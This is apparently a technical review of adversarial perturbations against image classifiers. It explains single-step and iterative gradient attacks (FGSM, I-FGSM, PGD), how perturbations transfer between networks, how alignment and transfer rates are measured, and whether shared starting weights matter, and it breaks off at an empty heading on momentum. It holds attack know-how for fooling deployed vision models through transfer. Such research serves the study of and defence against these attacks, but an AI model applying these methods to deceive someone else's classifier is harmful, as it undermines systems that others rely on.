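# Transfer of iterative adversarial perturbations between neural networks, and the effect of shared starting weights

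## Adversarial perturbations, iterative attacks and starting weights

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an input that makes a neural network misclassify it. Most of the research concerns images, where the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. A perturbation computed on one network often causes errors in a second network that the attacker has never examined. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because attackers can compute perturbations on their own network and use them against someone else's. It is also puzzling, because networks trained separately have quite different weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Part of the explanation may lie in what the networks share, which can include the training data, the architecture and sometimes the weights from which training began.

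### Classifiers and input gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of labels. For images, the input x is a list of pixel values; a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, three per pixel. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights, and then applies a simple non-linear function. The network outputs a probability for each label, and its prediction is the most probable one.

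The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the derivative with respect to the input. This input gradient, written ∇L(x, y), has one entry per pixel value, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly.

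### One step and many steps

An attack needs a budget that limits how much it can change the image, since otherwise it could replace the image with another one. Under an L-infinity budget ε, no pixel value may change by more than ε. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest untouched. The two kinds of ε are not comparable. Changing all 150,528 values by 16/255, a common L-infinity limit for pixel values between 0 and 1, gives an L2 length of about 24.

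The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

If the loss were a linear function of the input, this step would be the best possible one within an L-infinity budget, because each pixel value would contribute separately and so should move the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The L2 version, which the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes, divides the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking signs, so pixels with a larger effect on the loss move further.

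Real losses bend, and a gradient measured at the clean image can be wrong a short distance away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size α and recomputed the gradient after each:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The clip operation moves any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid pixel range, to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 on the 0–255 scale at each step, and used 20 steps for a budget of 16. They called this attack the basic iterative method. Most papers now use the name I-FGSM, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats the two as the same attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, uses ten steps of 1.6/255 within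 a budget of 16/255.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is nearly the same procedure as I-FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a step uphill on the loss followed by a projection, a move to the nearest point inside the budget. With an L-infinity budget, projection is the same as clipping. With an L2 budget, it shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. The practical difference is that PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, while I-FGSM starts from the image itself.

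A toy case shows why the extra steps matter. Take an "image" of three pixels, (a, b, c) = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), and a tiny network that computes one score:

s = 2a − 2b + c + 3 · max(0, 0.45 − c) − 0.2

A positive score means "cat", the correct label, and a negative one means "dog". The max term is a single hidden unit of a common type that outputs zero until c drops below 0.45. The two-label cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises as the score falls. The L-infinity budget is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1.

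At the clean image the hidden unit is off, and the score changes at rates of 2, −2 and 1 as a, b and c increase. The first step of the attack therefore lowers a, raises b and lowers c, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Because c is now below 0.45, the hidden unit switches on and the rate for c changes from 1 to −2. The second step therefore raises c, while still lowering a and raising b.

| Point | Pixels (a, b, c) | Score | Loss | Label |
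|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.40 | cat |
| I-FGSM, step one | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.35 | 0.53 | cat |
| I-FGSM, step two | (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) | −0.10 | 0.74 | dog |
| FGSM, full budget at once | (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.62 | cat |

The iterative attack succeeds where FGSM fails because it recomputes the gradient after each step, while FGSM relies on the first gradient for the whole perturbation. A third step would lower a to 0.3, and clipping would return it to 0.4. Under an L2 budget, a first step of length 0.1 would change the pixels by about (−0.067, 0.067, −0.033), preserving the proportions between the gradient's components that taking the sign discards. The correction to c depends on a kink specific to this network, which may help explain why iterative perturbations often transfer less well than single-step ones.

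Papers call the point where PGD begins a "random start". This is a random point in the space of images, say (0.52, 0.47, 0.61) in the toy case, and is unrelated to the weights from which the network's training started. Here, "random start" will mean random starting weights, and "the attack's starting point" will mean the point PGD draws. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, but the end points lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. Two PGD perturbations can therefore point in very different directions on the same network, depending on the attack's starting point, and any comparison between networks has to control for this.

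### What the attacker knows

All these attacks need the input gradient of the network they run on, and therefore its weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

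Transfer turns a white-box method into a black-box or grey-box attack. The attacker computes the perturbation on a source network (also "surrogate" or "substitute") to which they have full access, then tries the perturbed image on the target network (or "victim"). In a separate sense of the word, a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Kurakin and colleagues wanted targeted attacks because ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains many near-identical categories, so an untargeted attack may cause only a minor error, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Their variant steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones.

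In one grey-box attack relevant to starting weights, the attacker trains a copy of the target with the same architecture but a fresh initialization. Mądry and colleagues tried this against a network that they had hardened by training it on perturbed images. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Seven-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0% when computed on the network itself, but only to 64.2% when computed on the independently initialized copy. The attack therefore lost some of its effect in transfer, even though the two networks shared an architecture and training procedure. This loss can't be attributed to the starting weights, because a fresh training run usually changes other things too.

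### What a training run draws at random

Training a neural network starts from initial weights, which are usually sampled from a chosen probability distribution (*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, 2026). "Different starting weights" normally means another sample from the same distribution.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list what else varies between training runs. The program shuffles the training examples into a different order in each run and alters them at random, for example by flipping pictures left to right (augmentation). It may also switch off random units during training (dropout). The graphics processor's software libraries can return very slightly different results for the same calculation.

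A seed is a number that makes a pseudo-random generator produce the same draws in the same order each time. Seeds can fix the starting weights, the shuffling, the augmentation and the dropout. They can't fix the variation that comes from the processor's libraries. That variation can only be switched off, which reduced speed by roughly 15% for the library that Summers and Dinneen tested. What a seed controls also depends on the code. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed controls starting weights and data order in one set of experiments and starting weights alone in the others. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses separate seeds for starting weights and data order, which is necessary to isolate the effect of starting weights. Networks with different architectures can't have the same starting weights even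 if they use the same seed, because their weights have different shapes.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) treats a network's finished weights as a function of its starting weights and all the noise that enters during training. Two runs can therefore share starting weights but differ in noise. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, varying only that source. Pairs of networks with different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images, compared with 10.6% for pairs with the same starting weights and a different data order. Even changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount that the computer can represent produced roughly as much variation as any other source. These results concern clean images, and agreement between perturbations could behave differently, but they are a reason not to assume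 that sharing random starting weights makes the finished networks much more alike.

Networks can also start from pretrained weights, which come from a network that has already learned another task or dataset. Training that adapts these weights is called fine-tuning. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights start with the same learned weights, usually except for a new output layer. Kwok and colleagues slightly changed the weights of pretrained and randomly initialized networks and then continued training. The pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although this varied greatly between tasks. People use "shared initialization" both for networks that start from the same random weights and for networks that start from the same pretrained weights.

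### The discovery of transfer

Researchers knew of adversarial inputs for simple spam filters by 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) set off the modern work with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 length that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. They reported that a relatively large fraction of the resulting images also fooled networks trained from scratch with a different number of layers, different regularization (a penalty that discourages large weights) or different initial weights.

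The published tables never vary the initial weights alone. The nearest comparison used two networks of identical design, trained on separate halves of the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Perturbations just large enough to fool one network caused errors of 5.9% and 8.2% on the other, depending on direction. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations by about 40% on average, the errors rose to 43% and 27%, while random noise of the same size caused under 3%. So the direction of the perturbation transferred, although the smallest perturbations were often too small to fool the other network. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, found lower transfer on ImageNet, again with perturbations of minimal size, where 13% to 14% of single-step examples transferred between two separately trained versions of GoogLeNet.

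Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they behave almost linearly. Szegedy and colleagues had speculated that adversarial inputs lie in rare, scattered pockets, but Goodfellow and colleagues objected that such pockets would be unlikely to fall in the same places for different networks. In a linear model, a perturbation that changes each input by ε, following the signs of the weights, shifts the output by ε times the average weight size times the number of inputs. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε of 16/255, the shift is about 94. Random signs would typically produce a shift of about 0.24, because most of the changes would cancel out instead of adding up. Networks that behave almost linearly share this weakness, and if different networks all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same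 data, they are vulnerable in similar directions.

To test this, they computed perturbations on a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models made a mistake, the linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A highly non-linear model did so in only 54.3% of such cases. They also trained twelve networks on MNIST, each with a different seed for the starting weights, dropout and selection of training batches. The ensemble of all twelve had an error rate of 91.1% on perturbations aimed at the whole ensemble and 87.9% on perturbations aimed at only one member. The perturbations therefore transferred strongly between networks with different random starting weights, though the perturbation budget was large (0.25) and MNIST is an easy dataset.

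*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the linear explanation assumes. However, the idea that different networks learn similar functions from similar data does not depend on strict linearity, and there is evidence that the similarity appears early in training. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) gave two networks independent random starting weights and measured the angle between their perturbations after every training step. The directions began to align within the first few steps, before either network's accuracy had improved.

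If networks with different starting weights come to share directions so quickly, how closely do the perturbations of two trained networks agree on the same input? And how much do shared starting weights, random or pretrained, add to the agreement that the same data and architecture would produce anyway?

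## How agreement between two networks' perturbations is measured

Researchers measure agreement between two networks in two ways. Alignment is how closely the directions match when a perturbation is computed on each network for the same image. The transfer rate is how often the target network gives a wrong output on images perturbed using only the source network. The two tend to rise together, but neither determines the other. For example, perturbations can transfer most of the time between networks whose gradients are almost perpendicular.

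### Alignment

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between two vectors g and h:

cos θ = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

Here g · h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of g. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The two vectors are either the networks' input gradients or their final perturbations. For a single L2 step, both choices give the same cosine, because the perturbation points along the gradient. For FGSM, every entry of the perturbation is +ε or −ε, so if a fraction m of the signs match, the cosine is 2m − 1. A cosine of 0.28 means that the two perturbations move 64% of the pixel values in the same direction.

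Gradient alignment at the clean image doesn't describe a whole iterative attack. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared two networks' gradients along the path of I-FGSM and found that they grew less and less alike after some initial steps. Finished PGD perturbations vary with the attack's starting point, so comparing them between networks requires a baseline, the cosine between two runs on the same network.

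### The cosine of unrelated directions

We can judge whether a cosine is large by comparing it with the cosines that unrelated directions would give. Suppose two vectors in n dimensions have length 1, and the second has a random direction, with all directions equally likely. Rotating the axes doesn't change the angle between them, so we can assume the first vector points along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's entries add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/n. The cosine averages zero, because each value is as likely as its negative, so its typical size (its standard deviation) is 1/√n.

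A CIFAR-10 colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the cosine between two random directions has a typical size of about 0.018, an angle of about 89°. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the typical size is 0.0026. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also derives that random directions are nearly perpendicular, using the fact that most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives how the angles are distributed, including the most extreme ones.

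Angles far from 90° are very rare between random vectors with thousands of entries. When BenShmuel drew 100,000 random pairs of vectors with 3,072 entries each, the smallest angle was 85.29°. Even an angle of 74° has a cosine of 0.28, about 15 times the typical value for random pairs.

BenShmuel replaced every angle above 90° with 180° minus that angle before averaging. This removes the sign of the cosine. If half the images had a cosine of 0.3 and the other half −0.3, the average cosine would be zero, but the average angle after this replacement would be 72.5°.

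The 1/√n baseline also assumes that gradients can point in any direction. If they were confined to 100 dimensions, for example because neighbouring pixels always had similar gradients, unrelated networks would typically have cosines of about 0.1. Measuring untrained networks helps check this assumption. BenShmuel's pairs started at almost 90°, as the baseline predicts, and one fell below 40° after a single training step.

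### Two linear classifiers

Linear classifiers show how alignment affects transfer, because their gradients are the same everywhere. Suppose the source computes the score v · x + c and the target computes w · x + b, and a positive score means the correct label. The best L2 attack on the source moves the image a distance ε in the direction −v. This lowers the target's score by

ε · ‖w‖ · ρ

where ρ is the alignment, the cosine between v and w. An attack computed on the target itself would lower the score by ε · ‖w‖. The transferred attack is therefore ρ times as effective and needs 1/ρ times the budget. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same relation for any classifier whose loss is close to linear over the distance the attack covers.

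In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the gradient of the source's score at the clean image was (2, −2, 1), which has length 3. Let the target be a linear classifier with weights (2, 1, 2), also of length 3. The products of matching entries add up to 4, so the alignment is 4/(3 × 3), or about 0.44. A step of length 0.3 computed on the source changes the pixels by (−0.2, 0.2, −0.1) and lowers the target's score by 0.4. A direct attack of the same length lowers it by 0.9. If the target's score starts at 0.6, the direct attack needs a step of length 0.2 to reduce it to zero, and the transferred attack needs one of length 0.45.

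| Angle between the gradients | Cosine | Budget needed, compared with a direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1 times |
| 40° | 0.77 | 1.3 times |
| 74° | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 89° (typical of chance for n = 3,072) | 0.018 | 55 times |
| 107.5° | −0.30 | no budget is enough |

The figure expected by chance agrees with a theorem in *Robustness of classifiers*. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that a random perturbation must be roughly √n times as long as the smallest adversarial one to change a linear classifier's prediction. They extended the result to classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes, bends only slightly.

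Weak alignment can still give a high transfer rate if the attacker's budget is large. With eight times the minimum budget a direct attack needs, an attacker fools a linear target at any cosine above 0.125, or any angle below about 83°. With only the minimum budget, the same attacker would fail even at 40°. Unlike the cosine, the transfer rate depends on the budget and on how far the images lie from the target's decision boundary.

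The sign of the cosine also matters. At a cosine of −0.3, the perturbation raises the target's score for the correct class, so a larger budget makes the correct prediction more secure. Folding the angles into the range 0° to 90° discards the sign and would count this as agreement.

The relation changes slightly for L-infinity attacks because they use only the signs of the source's weights. In the example, a sign-based step of 0.2 per pixel lowers the target's score by 0.6, compared with 1.0 for a direct attack. This gives a ratio of 0.6, although the cosine between the weight vectors is still 0.44.

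Two linear classifiers can fit the same data and still not share their most natural adversarial directions. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, drew such a pair, in which moving straight towards one classifier's boundary never changes the other's labels. But they also proved that some direction fools every linear classifier that separates the data. It comes from the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest data points. Its weights have the form w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is a training point, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), no αᵢ is negative, and the products αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. For any other separating classifier, with weights w and constant b, this gives

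w · w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b)

The constant b doesn't affect the sum, because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. Since the classifier gets every training point right, yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) is positive for each point, and so the sum is positive too. Every separating classifier therefore has a positive cosine with w*. Two of them could each lie 60° from w* on opposite sides, which puts them 120° apart. Neither one's perturbation would fool the other, but a perturbation along w* would fool both, so low alignment between two classifiers doesn't prove that they share no weakness.

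### Weak alignment and high transfer in deep networks

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) measured both gradient similarity and transfer between five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04, which is above chance but still almost orthogonal, as the paper says. Yet a single L2 step along the source network's gradient fooled the other networks on 75% to 93% of 100 test images.

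The large budget is part of the explanation. These perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, which is more than an L-infinity budget of 16 allows. With an iterative optimiser, changes of only 1.2 to 1.6 fooled the source network on every image, and between 0% and 16% of those perturbations transferred. The range rose to 61% to 95% when Liu and colleagues let the optimiser make changes of about 23. Random noise of the same size caused errors on only 14% to 33% of images, so the direction of the perturbations also mattered.

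The linear rule probably can't explain all of this. It predicts that a cosine of 0.02 would require 50 times the direct budget, but a perturbation of size 23 is less than 20 times the size that already fooled the source. The networks' curvature seems to help. For one photograph, Liu and colleagues mapped the predictions on a plane containing VGG-16's gradient. Moving backwards along the gradient, which should have made the correct label more probable, also led to an error much sooner than moving in a random direction.

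Transfer also depends on which network is the source, while the cosine is the same in both directions. GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 had an average cosine of 0.01. Optimised perturbations from ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet on 89% of images, but those from GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 on 61%. One possible reason is the size of the target's gradient, which appears in the linear formula as ‖w‖. Because of this term, Demontis and colleagues describe alignment as only a relative measure of transferability.

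Curvature allows transfer even when the gradients are exactly perpendicular at the clean image. Let p and q be the changes to two pixels, and suppose the networks compute these scores:

source: 0.5 − p

target: 0.5 − q − 2p²

At the clean image, where p and q are zero, the source responds only to p and the target only to q, so the cosine is zero. The attack on the source raises p to 0.6. Halfway through, at p = 0.3, the cosine is already 0.77. By the end, the source's score has fallen to −0.1 and the target's to −0.22, so both networks misclassify the image.

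*TRS* (2021) proves a general version of this argument. Perpendicular gradients guarantee low transfer when the networks are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the image changes. If a gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a linear prediction over a distance ε is wrong by at most βε²/2. In the two-pixel example, β is 4 and ε is 0.6, so the error can be as large as 0.72, which equals the whole drop in the target's score.

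Gradient alignment is still a useful predictor of transfer. Demontis and colleagues trained a range of classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using separate training images for sources and targets. Pairs with better-aligned gradients produced more similar perturbations, and their transferred attacks came closer to matching the effect of direct ones. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that higher gradient similarity went with lower accuracy under attack for every pair of networks tested. In many cases, though, the similarity barely fell after transfer peaked during the source's training, so something else must have caused transfer to decline.

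### Which images count towards the transfer rate

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the fooling rate, the share of perturbed images that fool the target, as the most common measure of transfer. But researchers disagree about which images to include. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images. Before the attack, the target classifies 900 of them correctly, and the source also classifies 850 of those correctly. The attack fools the source on 500 of those 850, and 400 of the 500 also fool the target. The target also misclassifies another 50 images that it classified correctly before the attack, and it still misclassifies the 100 that it got wrong before the attack.

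| Counting rule | Errors counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 550 | 1,000 | 55% |
| Only images the target first classified correctly | 450 | 900 | 50% |
| Only images both networks first classified correctly and on which the attack fooled the source | 400 | 500 | 80% |
| Both networks correct before and wrong after, as a share of all images | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) counts all images, so errors that the target would have made anyway count as successes for the attack. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) exclude these errors in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, a study of detectors of manipulated faces, by counting only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing 100 images that all five networks classified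 correctly.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) both use the rule that gives 80%. *TRS* uses the rule that gives 40%, which is a joint rate. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* objects to joint rates because they also depend on both networks' accuracy and on how well the attack works on the source. The rule that gives 80% isolates transfer better, but it can make a weak attack look dangerous. An attack that fooled the source on only five images, and the target on four of them, would also score 80%.

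Some target networks are harder to fool than others, even with a direct attack, so *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also divides the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. If a direct attack succeeds on 60% of images and a transferred one on 45%, the normalised rate is 75%.

For targeted attacks, the transfer rate also depends on whether any wrong label counts or only the one the attacker chose. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) classifies a targeted perturbation that produces some other wrong label in the target network as untargeted transfer. Liu and colleagues submitted 100 targeted images, computed on VGG-16, to the commercial image-labelling service Clarifai. By their own subjective judgement, 57% received labels irrelevant to the true content, but only 2% received labels close to the attack's target labels.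 Among the five ImageNet networks, the attacker's chosen label transferred in at most 4% of cases. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports four measures for the same transfers, including separate targeted and untargeted rates.

Researchers also define errors differently. In Liu and colleagues' single-step attack from GoogLeNet to ResNet-152, the target's top label was wrong for 75% of images, but its top five labels excluded the correct one for only 47%.

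### The shared subspace and the distance between boundaries

A cosine compares one direction per network, but many directions can fool a network on the same image. Tramèr and colleagues tried to count the mutually perpendicular directions that fool one network, and how many of these also fool a second.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for perturbations of length at most ε that raise the source network's loss by at least γ. If the loss is roughly linear, each perturbation must have a cosine of at least α = γ / (ε‖∇L‖) with the gradient. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the number of such perturbations, k, is at most 1/α² if they are perpendicular to each other. One can reach this limit by rotating the axes until the gradient lies at the same angle to k of them and using those axes as the perturbations. With 25 directions,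 each has a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient, an angle of about 78°. Since they didn't know how large γ had to be for a misclassification, they tried several values and kept the set with the most successful perturbations.

For two fully connected MNIST networks of different depths and an L2 budget of 5, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the source, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the shared directions are a small part of the whole space. Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to length 5, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. Two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, shared far fewer directions, with an average of 15.18 fooling the source and 2.24 also fooling the target.

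The figure of about 25 depends on the perturbation budget and the search method. Under the linear approximation, the number of directions on the source grows with the square of the budget, so doubling ε would quadruple it. A different search, which stayed within the region where the source was exactly linear, yielded only 2.58 directions, of which 0.45 transferred. The main method follows the gradient at the clean image, so it doesn't describe iterative attacks. Tramèr and colleagues left the equivalent construction for L-infinity budgets as an open problem. The networks also differed in depth, so the experiment can't separate the data's contribution to the shared space from other causes.

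Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the networks' decision boundaries are. They moved each image along a straight line in steps of 0.05 and recorded where the source's and the target's predictions changed. They did this in an adversarial direction, in a random direction, and towards the nearest test image with a different label. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the source's boundary.

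For two neural networks, the average distance to the source's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the source's and target's boundaries was 0.32. The gap grew to 0.63 when the target had been trained on perturbed images as a defence. Even then, a perturbation of about 2.3 would on average be enough to cross both boundaries, well within the budget of 5. These measurements explain the high transfer rate more directly than a cosine does, because they show where the target's boundary lies along the path of the attack. They don't show whether the target has a much closer boundary in some other direction, as a low cosine would suggest.

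Two accurate models can both be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations without having decision boundaries that are close together. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image so that their signs matched in 7s and differed in 3s. A quadratic model can rely completely on this pattern, which a linear model can't use. Both models were still easy to fool, the quadratic one by flipping the signs of the two pixels, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other.

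## What repeated attack steps do to transfer

Extra steps make an iterative attack stronger on the source network. For years, many researchers believed that these steps also made the attack transfer less well, and that an attacker who couldn't examine the target would therefore do better with a single large step.

### The 2016 comparison

This belief comes largely from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which compared attacks on four ImageNet classifiers trained from scratch. Networks A and B both used the Inception v3 design but had different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. Network C was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and D was the newer Inception v4.

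The researchers perturbed 1,000 test images within an L-infinity budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. I-FGSM and its targeted variant, which aims for the least likely label, each took 20 steps of size 1. The transfer rate is the share of images fooling the source network that also made the target network give any wrong label.

| Attack | Error on A, the source | Transfer rate, A to B | Transfer rate, A to D | Error on B, all images |
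|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 46% | 33% | 51% |
| Least likely label, iterative | 100% | 13% | 9% | 32% |

The stronger an attack was on the source, the lower its transfer rate. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that strength and transfer rate might be inversely related. They mentioned overfitting to the source's weights as one possible explanation, but didn't investigate it.

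In the last column of the table, which counts all images, one-step FGSM and I-FGSM are almost level. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so FGSM newly fooled A on roughly 43% of the images and I-FGSM on 56%. Multiplying by the transfer rates shows that FGSM fooled both networks on about 24% of all images and I-FGSM on about 26%. FGSM's higher transfer rate therefore comes from fewer successes on the source, probably on easier images. However, FGSM did better on a stricter measure, pushing the correct label out of B's top five on 28% of images, compared with 17% for I-FGSM.

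Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, avoided the filtering problem by using 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly. With the same perturbation budget for both attacks and ten steps for I-FGSM, FGSM transferred modestly better in ten of the twelve pairings of undefended networks. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, for example, FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of images and I-FGSM on 22.8%. From Inception v4 to Inception v3, I-FGSM did better, with 35.8% against 32.7%. Other papers repeated in general terms that one-step attacks transfer better. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, for instance, describes the multi-step attack as less transferable even though it causes a higher error rate on the source network.

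### How a perturbation can fit its source too closely

Dong and colleagues compare computing a perturbation to training a network. The perturbation corresponds to the weights, the source network corresponds to the training data, and transfer corresponds to performance on new data. On this view, I-FGSM overfits the source network, while FGSM underfits because it relies on a linear approximation that fails far from the image.

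The overfitting would arise from recomputing the source's gradient at each step. The gradient at the clean image mixes directions that raise the loss on many networks with directions that raise it only on the source. FGSM takes one step using this gradient. I-FGSM takes a short step and recomputes the gradient, which now reflects how the source's loss curves at the new point. Each further step adapts the perturbation to more of these local details, whether or not other networks share them, because the attack uses only the source's loss. The perturbed image may end up in a small region where the source makes an error but other networks don't. Li and colleagues' finding that two networks' gradients become less alike along the path of I-FGSM fits this account.

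The three-pixel cat-and-dog example shows the effect. I-FGSM reached (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) and fooled the source, while FGSM reached (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) and failed. Suppose the target computes the score 2a − 2b + c, without the source's hidden unit. Its score is 0.9 for the clean image, 0.1 for the I-FGSM image and −0.1 for the FGSM image. Only the FGSM image fools the target, because only its score is negative. I-FGSM fails on the target because it had raised c again in response to a kink that the target doesn't have.

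### Step size, step count and stopping rule

When Dong and colleagues increased the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten, the attack's success rate on other networks gradually fell. They took this as proof of overfitting. But they also followed the common convention of setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so each step became smaller as the number of steps increased.

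This convention leaves part of the budget unused. With ten steps of 1.6, a pixel reaches the limit of 16 only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign is positive eight times and negative twice, the pixel ends up 9.6 from where it started. FGSM moves every pixel the full 16, apart from those that would leave the valid range. The iterative perturbation therefore has a smaller L2 length, although both attacks have the same L-infinity budget.

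Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, varied step size and step count separately, using ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255. Transfer improved with more steps of the same size, and with larger steps when the count stayed the same. With enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM, and its transfer then levelled off. They concluded that the usual version of I-FGSM transfers poorly because it takes too few steps. Transfer also rose with the perturbation's L2 length. But length can't fully explain the improvement, because FGSM already has close to the greatest length the budget allows and I-FGSM still overtook it, so the later steps must also have found better directions.

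In other experiments, too, transfer didn't simply decline with each step. *LGV* (2022), a study of attacks that use several versions of one source network, reports that ordinary I-FGSM on a single network reached its best transfer at around 50 steps for every target. In an experiment that separated the effects of data, architecture and training randomness, transfer between retrained copies of one architecture rose slightly between 5 and 100 steps. Later steps may still fit the source more than they fit other networks, but they don't usually undo the transfer gained in earlier steps.

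Transfer also depends on when the attack stops. An attack that stops as soon as the source makes an error leaves the image just beyond the source's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may lie further on. This is why the minimal perturbations in Liu and colleagues' experiments transferred so much less than the enlarged ones. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to keep the perturbation small while causing an error by a chosen margin. With up to 250 steps, it fooled Inception v3 every time but transferred to Inception v4 on only 5.7% of images, compared with 14.8% for I-FGSM. The attack was using its steps to make the perturbation smaller, so the low rate isn't good evidence against taking many steps.

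### Momentum and random transformations

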